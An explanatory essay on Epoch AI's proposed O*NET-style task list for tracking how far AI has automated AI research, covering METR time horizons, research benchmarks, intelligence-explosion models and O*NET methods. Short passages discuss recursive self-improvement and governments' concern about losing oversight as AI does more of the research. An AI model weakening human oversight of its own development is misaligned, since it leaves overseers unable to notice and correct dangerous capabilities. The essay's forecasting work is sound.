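# Epoch AI's O*NET-style task list for tracking the automation of AI research

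## What did Epoch AI propose, and why does the automation of AI research matter?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering done to develop and improve AI systems. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, now give a growing share of this work to AI systems, a shift that researchers call the automation of AI R&D. It is hard to tell how far this has gone, partly because there is no settled list of the tasks involved. In June 2026, three researchers drew up a first list. They broke the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and scored each by how much of it current AI does. They modeled the list on O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks.

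Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published the list on 17 June 2026 in an essay for Epoch AI, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI and runs its own tests of AI systems. Denain leads its Insights team, Ho is a researcher there, and Kwon works on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The essay appeared in Gradient Updates, Epoch AI's newsletter for "more opinionated or informal takes", with a notice that posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the organisation's. The three are well informed, but their list is not an official or agreed measure. They call it a first attempt and provide a feedback form for readers to report tasks that are missing or wrongly described.

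### One project from idea to result

Take a single small project. Language models learn partly by attempting problems and receiving a score for each attempt, and a researcher suspects that a model would improve faster if the training also made use of its earlier mistakes. The idea is a real one: Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested AI systems against a recent method of this kind, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization. A simplified version of the project would pass through the four stages that Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, distinguish. (Kwon is a co-author of that paper too.)

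The researcher first has to pick this idea over others, since every experiment takes computing power that another could have used. To design the experiment, someone writes and debugs code that changes the training procedure, gathers practice problems, and sets up a fair comparison. For example, they might train one copy of a small model the old way and another the new way, with the same problems and the same budget. Running the experiment may involve little more than starting the program, but a large run uses many machines, and people have to watch for failures and step in to fix them. Researchers then analyze the results. The new method might score two points higher, but only on arithmetic, or only because a bug gave it extra training steps. The findings suggest another experiment, and the researchers repeat the process until somebody decides whether to try the method on the company's next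 large model.

Choosing a research idea and deciding whether to scale it up take a different skill from most of the work in between. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the automation of AI research in July 2025. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), assigns hypotheses, experimental design and the interpretation of unexpected results to research scientists, and coding, monitoring and bug-fixing to research engineers, though it notes that the two jobs overlap. Experiments also depend on hiring, fundraising and buying hardware.

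AI took on the engineering work in AI research first. Researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) judged engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, with data up to May 2026, describes much the same divide. Claude models match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still fall well short of them at choosing goals. Researchers call this remaining human skill "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

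Definitions of AI research vary slightly. Toner and colleagues count only work that makes AI more capable, including the design of better chips. Chan and colleagues also count research on safety and security. Their wider definition is more useful to anyone worried about risk, because a company might automate its capabilities research faster than its safety research, and a definition that excluded safety would hide that difference.

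### Ability, use and speed

A coding test can show that an AI system is able to write the altered training code, but not whether the researcher hands over that job or whether the result then arrives any sooner. These three questions are easy to confuse, and some definitions of automation combine use with speed. Toner and colleagues define automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D, so a tool that everyone used to no effect would not count. Chan and colleagues define it as the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, whatever the effect on speed, so whether the automation achieved anything remains a separate question.

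Evidence about ability comes mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks on which evaluators score AI systems. Toner and colleagues treat them as leading indicators, because an AI system must be able to do a task before people adopt it for that task. But test conditions differ from working conditions. A model that writes clean code for a self-contained exercise may do worse in a company's large codebase. A researcher may also spend so long explaining a task to the model that doing it by hand would have been quicker.

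Evidence about how AI companies use AI in their own work comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This does not show that research became several times faster, and Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In at least one well-known study, which Toner and colleagues cite, AI tools slowed software developers down.

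Uplift is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. The pace of AI progress is how quickly the models improve. Uplift increases that pace, but by a smaller factor. Suppose that writing the code for the training experiment takes three days and the training run takes seven. An AI system that wrote the code instantly would give the researcher enormous uplift on coding but shorten the project only from ten days to seven. The blogger Linch (2026) adds in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that progress also depends on chips and data, which do not automatically increase when researchers work faster, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first.

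The size of the discount is disputed. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. It has also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that speeding up the researchers' labour about fivefold would be enough. The two estimates differ by a factor of about eight.

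More recent evidence favours the lower threshold. According to Linch, the independent AI evaluator METR found in November 2026 that AI capabilities at Anthropic had advanced twice as fast in 2026 as in the previous year and a half. Linch says METR attributes almost all of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If METR is right, Anthropic's conversion rate looks too pessimistic, unless uplift at the company has grown about tenfold since the spring.

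### The feedback loop

AI R&D differs from other work that AI might speed up because its product is better AI. A model helps find a better training method, the method produces a more capable model, and that model does more of the next round of research or does it better. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine to surpass human intelligence would set off an "intelligence explosion", and the term now refers to a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine full automation, where a system handles the whole cycle from research question to finished model. A loop that needs no human intervention is usually called recursive self-improvement, the term used in the *Technical primer* that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published in November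 2026.

This kind of feedback loop does not necessarily make progress accelerate without limit. Suppose developing a new generation of AI takes twelve months, and each generation is good enough at research to halve the time to the next. The intervals are twelve months, six, three, and so on, and their total never exceeds twenty-four, so in theory an endless series of generations fits into two years. Now suppose ideas become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and each generation takes a quarter longer than the last: twelve months, fifteen, nearly nineteen. AI is still improving AI, but progress is slowing. Or suppose the time halves as before but can't fall below three months, because training a large model takes that long whoever designs it. The pace of new generations then levels off at four times the original rate.

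Researchers have tried to establish formally which of these pictures is closest. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive a condition for explosive growth from an economic model. In that model, automation can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas in two ways: advances in one area of research make other areas more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent models of this type suggest, though growth could still be faster than exponential. The speed of growth depends heavily on the generation time, which is the time it takes to complete one cycle of the loop.

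Toner and colleagues report that experts with strong views at a workshop fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting a plateau well short of that. Each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. For example, sceptics could see a task that AI still fails at as a lasting obstacle, while enthusiasts could see it as a software problem that will soon be fixed. Participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now.

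Epoch AI notes in a footnote that, depending on the definition, an intelligence explosion could start well before full automation, because AI systems would probably already be making researchers substantially more productive. Anthropic similarly argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste. It says most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so a person who only sets directions can steer far more work than before. One objection is that setting directions, or checking all that output, then becomes the bottleneck and limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Anthropic concedes that this could happen with human review of code.

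AI research may start to accelerate before it is fully automated, so someone who watches only for the day when AI takes over the last human task may notice the acceleration late. Toner and colleagues add that the hardest tasks, such as setting the direction of research, may yield little evidence of progress until shortly before full automation. Measurement should therefore track partial automation, which requires breaking AI research down into its component tasks.

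### Who wants to know, and why

The automation of AI research matters to forecasters because it may make their other predictions unreliable. A trend in AI capabilities that held while people did the research is a poor guide to a period in which AI does it, so estimates of when powerful AI will arrive depend heavily on when AI takes over the research.

AI companies have made automating AI research a goal. OpenAI, for example, has announced that it intends to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Chan and colleagues note that a company pursuing this goal has practical questions to answer, such as whether its human reviewers are keeping up with the work that AI produces and whether to spend more on safety research.

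Governments worry about keeping control of AI. If AI does more of the research, fewer people may understand how a new model came about, and if the research also goes faster, there is less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond to it. The AI Security Institute warns that faster research could outpace model testing and the development of safeguards. On the day the institute published its primer, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI development might be approaching a moment when it involves "little or no human at all". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for developers to be open with governments about the risks and for independent experts to check how developers manage those risks.

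Automation could also help with oversight. Chan and colleagues observe that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Whether the overall effect on oversight is good or bad is a factual question, but outsiders have little evidence to answer it. Toner and colleagues say the public evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Much of an acceleration in AI research could therefore happen before anyone outside a company knew.

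### The proposal

Denain, Kwon and Ho of Epoch AI propose listing the tasks that make up AI research and tracking AI's share of the work. They object that experts often forecast the automation of AI research by extending a trend in something easy to measure, such as computing power, even though those experts care about how close AI is to doing the research. They compiled the tasks from a review of earlier studies and their own brainstorming, grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle, and rated each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. Repeating the ratings over time could show what fraction of the work AI has taken over. The list could also show which parts of the job an improved benchmark score covers and which it doesn't. Researchers could report their uplift from AI task by task, and companies could sort their internal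 records of AI use under the same headings and describe their models in terms outsiders can compare. Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own research.

The authors write that even with a perfectly comprehensive list, someone would still have to measure how AI performs on each task, and they describe their own ratings as "quite subjective". In the training experiment, a forecaster using the list would see that monitoring a run is part of the work and that a coding benchmark does not test it. Someone would still have to put an AI system in charge of a run to find out whether it can do the monitoring.

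## Why are computing power, time horizons and benchmarks not enough?

Denain, Kwon and Ho of Epoch AI grant that extending a line on a graph, though crude, works well enough to count as the state of the art in AI forecasting. But they doubt the lines available to forecasters, which track computing power, the length of task an AI can finish, or benchmark scores.

### Effective compute

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He argued that readers only had to believe in straight lines on a graph to accept this. The graph showed effective compute, which is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a company trains its next model with ten times as much computation, and its researchers have found a method that gets the same result with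 a third of the computation, effective compute grows thirtyfold. The graph has a logarithmic scale, so steady exponential growth looks like a straight line.

Researchers can estimate both ingredients, at least roughly, but no amount of computation corresponds directly to an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner linked the two by comparing models with people. His graph puts GPT-4 level with a smart high-schooler and an automated researcher some way further up. Epoch AI says, plausibly, that one has to go on "vibes" here. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, two forecasters who accept the same trend but differ by a factor of a thousand over how much computation a researcher's work requires will give dates three years apart. Better measurements of computation would not resolve their disagreement.

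The graph also covers only base models, which have had little beyond their initial training. It leaves out what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", the gains from changes such as letting a model use tools or work through a problem at length. METR, the AI evaluator, has built a test of what finished systems can do, which would include those gains.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software and research engineering. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

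METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR estimated the length of 21 tasks for which it had no human times.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. AI succeeds less often at tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to this decline. On the curve, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where t is how long the task takes people, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task as long as the horizon has odds of one to one, or a 50% chance of success. If β is 1, a task a quarter as long as the horizon has odds of four to one,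 or an 80% chance, and a task four times as long as the horizon has a 20% chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, fits these numbers almost exactly. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives its time horizon as 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The gap matters for research because someone has to find and fix the failures.

Among tasks about as long as its 50% time horizon, a model may always succeed at some and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. METR runs each task six times. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task,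 it would fail all six runs on only about one task in 64.

Something other than length therefore decides many of the outcomes. Ord first proposed that an AI has a constant chance of going wrong for each minute of human work, and later concluded that the rate of failure falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success curves cannot show whether the rate really falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. If errors simply build up over time, better reliability will let AI move from short research tasks to long ones. But if AI fails at particular kinds of task, a forecaster needs to know which kinds, and an average over all tasks hides this. GPT-5's results suggest that the kind of task matters a good deal, which is a point in favour of Epoch AI's list.

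### The latest figures, and METR's own warnings

In the 2025 paper, time horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and doubled about every seven months. Growth has since been faster. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old suite. Part of that difference comes from the choice of tasks. METR thinks the new ones probably differ somewhat in difficulty. The table gives estimates from the enlarged suite. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra wrote after joining METR.

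| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widened because the suite had few tasks left that the best models failed. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

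On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also states that measuring them is becoming more difficult. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

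The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis with uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

But each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, whereas beyond thirty minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was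 below thirty minutes, so the growth since then, which was above it, is more impressive.

METR warns against treating the horizon as a measure of how much of a job AI can do. Its human testers start each task with little context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and people who know a project are much quicker. When METR compared times on real fixes to its own code, outside contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a contractor's week of work would take a maintainer between about two hours and a day. Almost all the tasks used for the published horizons come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score the result. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and goals that no program can score, so METR says that even an eight-hour horizon does not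 mean that AI can automate them.

### From a time horizon to a "superhuman coder"

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that does the work of an AI company's best coders faster and more cheaply. One of its methods was to decide what time horizon such a system would need and extend METR's trend to see when AI would reach it. In the scenario, the automation of the rest of AI R&D would follow.

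A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on the assumptions. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, that is a little over nine doublings away. AI would get there in the second half of 2030 at seven months per doubling, and in spring 2028 at four months per doubling. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the date would be spring 2027. That last assumption also makes the horizon infinite by the middle of 2028, which is a reason for caution about extending the curve very far. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a year instead of a month, the seven-month trend would take about two years longer to get there.

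AI 2027 used an accelerating curve for time horizons, which at first predicted much faster progress than occurred. In a reply to tdo's LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a reader noted that the curve implied a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of that year. GPT-5 had just managed 25 minutes. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was only about five hours, at 50% success rather than 80%.

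Cotra then erred in the other direction. The long-run trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and in January her median forecast was higher, at 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too conservative. A working week is well above her median and close to 40 hours, a level she had given the horizon only a one-in-five chance of exceeding.

Even with a perfect forecast of time horizons, we would not know how long a horizon AI needs to automate AI research. Effective compute has the same problem, since we don't know how much of it is needed to match a human researcher. Epoch AI also doubts that task length is the right thing to ask about. It points out that an AI that can fine-tune a small copy of GPT-2 may still be unable to run five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success.

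### What research benchmarks test

Some benchmarks test AI research skills directly. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024 and later included in its time horizon suite, has seven machine learning engineering problems. Each is an eight-hour task, and an AI passes if it matches the average score people reach in about that time. MLE-bench uses past data science competitions, in which the AI has to train a model that predicts well on unseen data. In PaperBench, the AI has to write code from scratch to reproduce the results of published machine learning papers.

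These tests are demanding and cover a real part of the job. In the example of training a model on its own mistakes, they help show whether an AI could write the new training code, get it to run and improve the score. But in each test, someone else has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as a good result. Chan and colleagues observe that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and measure little of the ability to come up with research ideas or decide which to pursue. These benchmarks also don't test whether an AI can coordinate several projects or look after a large training run.

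Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) names realism and cost as practical reasons for the gaps. Outsiders cannot easily see how the most important research happens inside AI companies, and a test at realistic scale would need a great many expensive chips.

Researchers have begun to fill some of the gaps. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. METR's November update includes a task in which models design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful.

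The tasks that benchmarks neglect are not always the hardest for AI, however. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, its agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models. Checking on a run is only part of looking after it, but the agents did better at these checks than at coding, which benchmarks do test.

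The existing tests are also becoming too easy. Epoch AI wrote in August that METR's time horizon had "saturated", meaning that the best models passed so many of the tasks that the score could no longer separate them. A saturated benchmark no longer measures progress, even on the activities it covers. On the curve described above, with β equal to 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon would pass about five in six tasks of eight hours, the length of every RE-Bench problem.

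### Searching under the streetlight

Epoch AI uses "streetlighting" for the forecasting mistake of "extrapolating whatever happens to be easiest to measure". The term refers to an old joke about a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, not because he dropped them there. With a list of everything AI R&D involves, forecasters could at least see how much of it they aren't measuring.

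The mistake matters because AI probably improves faster on some tasks than on others. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from a score. This works best when a program can check the answer, which also makes a task suitable for a benchmark. Companies can therefore train models most effectively on the kinds of task that are easiest to test. Choosing a research direction has no such score, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

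Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the AI is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but improved at a similar rate on these and the less messy ones. That is reassuring about the trend, but even the messier tasks were scored automatically. When METR judged AI output as a whole in follow-up work, instead of relying on an automatic score, performance dropped substantially.

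*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) suggests a much larger gap. Ramez Naam estimated METR-style horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models from their benchmark scores, then compared them with the horizons the companies reported for their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Differences in how the horizons were measured may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. If the companies timed tasks by how long their own experts need, METR's finding about contractors could account for a good part of the difference. And if more than a fifth of the internal tasks were impossible for anyone, no model could reach 80% on them.

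People who extrapolate trends can fairly reply that a forecast needs a series of measurements, and METR's covers models from 2019 onwards. The trend has held up through a change of tasks and an outsider's reanalysis. Cotra's forecast, which did little more than round the trend up, came within about a factor of two over a year in which AI changed enormously. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes METR's measure, notes that the AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Epoch AI has rated its tasks only once, in June 2026, and one set of ratings can't show a trend. For now, the list is a worse forecasting tool than METR's measure, which is less complete but has seven years of data.

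The trend may also be evidence about tasks it doesn't measure. Epoch AI has found that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, even in seemingly unrelated subjects, and METR's time horizon followed the same pattern until it saturated. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. One is that AI has something like general intelligence, in which case research taste should improve along with everything else, and forecasters can safely track whichever task is easiest to measure. The other is that companies work on many subjects at once, collecting training data for each. In that case, the correlation holds only among abilities that companies know how to train, and a rising coding score is weak evidence about research taste.

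METR's November results fit the second explanation a little better. The horizon on checkable tasks had reached a working week, but the same generation of models could not design one evaluation that METR's staff wanted to use. Still, a single round of results cannot show whether AI is improving slowly at such work or started from a lower level. To find out, someone has to test the neglected tasks repeatedly, and the list is useful for identifying them even if nobody extrapolates from it.

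If the ratings one day form a trend, forecasters will still need to know which tasks AI must take over before an intelligence explosion can begin, as Denain, Kwon and Ho concede. Until somebody works that out, forecasters will have to judge where on the trend line the explosion would begin, as they do with effective compute.

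## What is O*NET, and how is it used to study AI and work?

Economists who study automation usually divide jobs into tasks and ask which of them a machine could do. For American jobs, they mostly take the tasks from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) compares 19 major studies of AI's impact on work, 16 of which used O\*NET data. The review was written for the O\*NET programme, where Lewis works. Denain, Kwon and Ho of Epoch AI used the same approach as the economists but wrote their own tasks, because O\*NET describes AI research too vaguely to be useful. Economists' experience with O\*NET shows how task lists can be used and what problems they tend to have.

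### How O\*NET is built

O\*NET describes 923 occupations and lists 18,797 task statements for them, or about twenty per occupation. Each task statement is a sentence about one part of the job. For example, one of the statements for human factors engineers, who fit equipment to the people using it, is about collecting data by watching people work.

The National Center for O\*NET Development, which runs the database, gets most of its information on tasks from questionnaires given to people who do each job, or to occupational experts where such workers are hard to sample. Respondents state whether each task is part of the job, rate its importance from 1 to 5, and choose one of seven frequencies, from yearly or less to hourly or more. O\*NET publishes the averages and classifies a task as "core" if at least 67% of respondents consider it relevant and its average importance is 3 or more, and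 as "supplemental" otherwise.

The number of respondents can be small. In O\*NET's *Task Statements* file, the entry about watching people work is based on 20 responses from occupational experts in August 2024. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) criticizes the small samples and infrequent updates. Some ratings are also missing. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), which matches instructions that people write for AI agents to O\*NET tasks, excluded 846 statements because they had no valid importance rating, including every task of 26 occupations.

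O\*NET also doesn't record how long people spend on each task. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, convert O\*NET's task frequencies into shares of working time, but they have to assume that all the tasks in an occupation take equally long. That would be a poor assumption for AI research, where someone might glance at a training run every hour and spend a week each quarter deciding what to train next.

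### An exposure study, step by step

Most studies use O\*NET to estimate exposure, meaning how far AI could help with a task or perform it, whether or not anyone uses it that way. The best known is *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues from OpenAI, the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere. Its title means that generative pre-trained transformers, the models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies, like the steam engine. The study covered 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from the O\*NET release of the time.

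They then rated each task on whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. Some tasks, such as summarizing a long document, might need only the model. For others, the model would need extra software, for example to search a company's records. They combined the ratings into three scores, which differ only in how they count the tasks that need extra software.

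| Rating | Meaning | Narrow score | Middle score | Broad score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exposure | AI would not halve the time at equal quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct exposure | A language model alone could halve the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exposure with software | A model could halve the time with software built around it | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The researchers rated the tasks using the rubric, as did GPT-4 and people who had experience reviewing model outputs for OpenAI. The researchers acknowledged that the human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations, so they might misjudge work they had never done.

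An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. Suppose an occupation has 15 tasks, of which five are directly exposed, six are exposed with software and four are not exposed. Its narrow score is 5/15, or 33%. The middle score counts the six tasks exposed with software as half, which gives 8/15, or 53%. The broad score counts them fully, which gives 11/15, or 73%.

The average also depends on how much weight each task gets. *Who Delegates to AI?* weights tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings. If an occupation had two tasks, an exposed one with an importance of 4.5 and an unexposed one with an importance of 1.5, its exposure would be 50% with a simple average and 75% when weighted by importance.

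Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80% of American workers had jobs where AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and about 19% had jobs where it could affect at least half. They found that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of tasks. Adding software raised this to 47–56%, so most of the exposure depended on the raters' guesses about software that hardly existed in 2023.

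Exposure scores of this kind are poorly suited to tracking progress. A task gets the same rating whether AI halves the time it takes or does all of it unaided, so once a task counts as directly exposed, later improvements in AI can't raise its score. In the example of training a model on its own mistakes, writing the training code would have counted as directly exposed as soon as AI could save the researcher half the time. Its score would not change when AI became able to write and test the code alone, although that step matters a great deal for the automation of research.

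Exposure also only moderately predicts what people do with AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of American workers about their use of generative AI. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in adoption between occupations and tasks, "but far from all". In most occupations and tasks where people used AI, fewer than half of the workers had adopted it. A task can therefore be exposed, and in some workplaces automated, while most of the people who do it still work as before.

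### Matching real conversations to tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports that starts from what people do with Anthropic's Claude models, rather than what the models can do. It draws on samples of real conversations. For its January 2026 report, Anthropic had Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts, such as how complex the task was and whether Claude succeeded. A similar process assigns conversations to O\*NET tasks.

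Suppose someone asks Claude why a program keeps crashing. Claude reads the transcript and picks the closest O\*NET task, which might be correcting errors in programs. O\*NET lists that task under computer programmers, so Anthropic can compare the conversation with official statistics on programmers' wages and employment. This link to other data is a large part of O\*NET's appeal. In its latest report, from June 2026, Anthropic found that work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much computation as those matched to the worst-paid third.

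Researchers can also use O\*NET's fixed list to track how AI use changes over time. The Decoder reported that the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of the traffic on Claude's website in November 2025 to 19% three months later, so people were using Claude for a wider range of work.

A match shows what kind of work someone asked for, but not their job. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, yet only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic suggests that managers mostly use Claude for other tasks. For example, if the head of a research team asks for a script, the index counts the request as programming.

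Many requests could also belong to several occupations. Almost anyone might ask for help with an email, so broader categories sometimes suit the data better. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) sorted 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot into O\*NET's general work activities, which many occupations share. But Bick and colleagues found that measures based on chat logs put too many conversations into generic activities.

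A match also doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. In the June report, when people got a blog post or article out of an ordinary chat or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the median session had a single human prompt. The requests were similar, but people steered the writing throughout in chat and Cowork, while Claude did nearly all of it in Claude Code. Anthropic therefore also rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5. Across all conversations, the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of work.

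In March 2026, Anthropic introduced "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. It draws on O\*NET's tasks, Claude usage data and the older ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. In the June report, Anthropic compared it with estimates from about 9,700 users of how much AI could do in their own jobs. Their estimates were higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure, the share of tasks that a language model could in principle do.

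The three measures agree fairly well on which occupations are more exposed, but they disagree about how much of each job AI can do. Some of that disagreement arises because the survey reached unusually heavy users, and because few people do every task that O\*NET lists for their occupation. Survey answers also varied with experience. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. They may know about difficulties that newcomers haven't met yet. The choice of raters can therefore change the result noticeably, even when all of them do the job themselves.

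### Why not use O\*NET for AI research?

O\*NET has no entry for researchers at frontier AI companies. Epoch AI considers the closest entry to be "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which lists 15 tasks. The first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", describes almost anything an AI researcher does. Others, such as adjusting budgets and maintaining network hardware, have little to do with research.

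In the example of training a model on its own mistakes, the researcher chooses the idea, writes the code, watches the run and works out whether a higher score is real. All four would fit under that first task. If AI took over the coding this year and the choice of ideas three years later, raters using O\*NET's wording could not record the difference. They would have to give a single rating to both the work AI does well and the work it does badly, and two raters might disagree only because they had different parts of the job in mind.

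This vagueness is reasonable given that O\*NET has to cover the whole American economy. Most of its users want to compare occupations or advise people on careers, and twenty tasks per occupation may be enough for that. Epoch AI doubts that anyone could describe every job in enough detail to track a field as new and small as frontier AI research, so it proposes a separate list for that field alone.

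### Tasks that the lists leave out

Until recently, it was also hard to tell how incomplete O\*NET's task list was. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking workers what they do. Lewis, of the O\*NET centre, co-authored this paper too.

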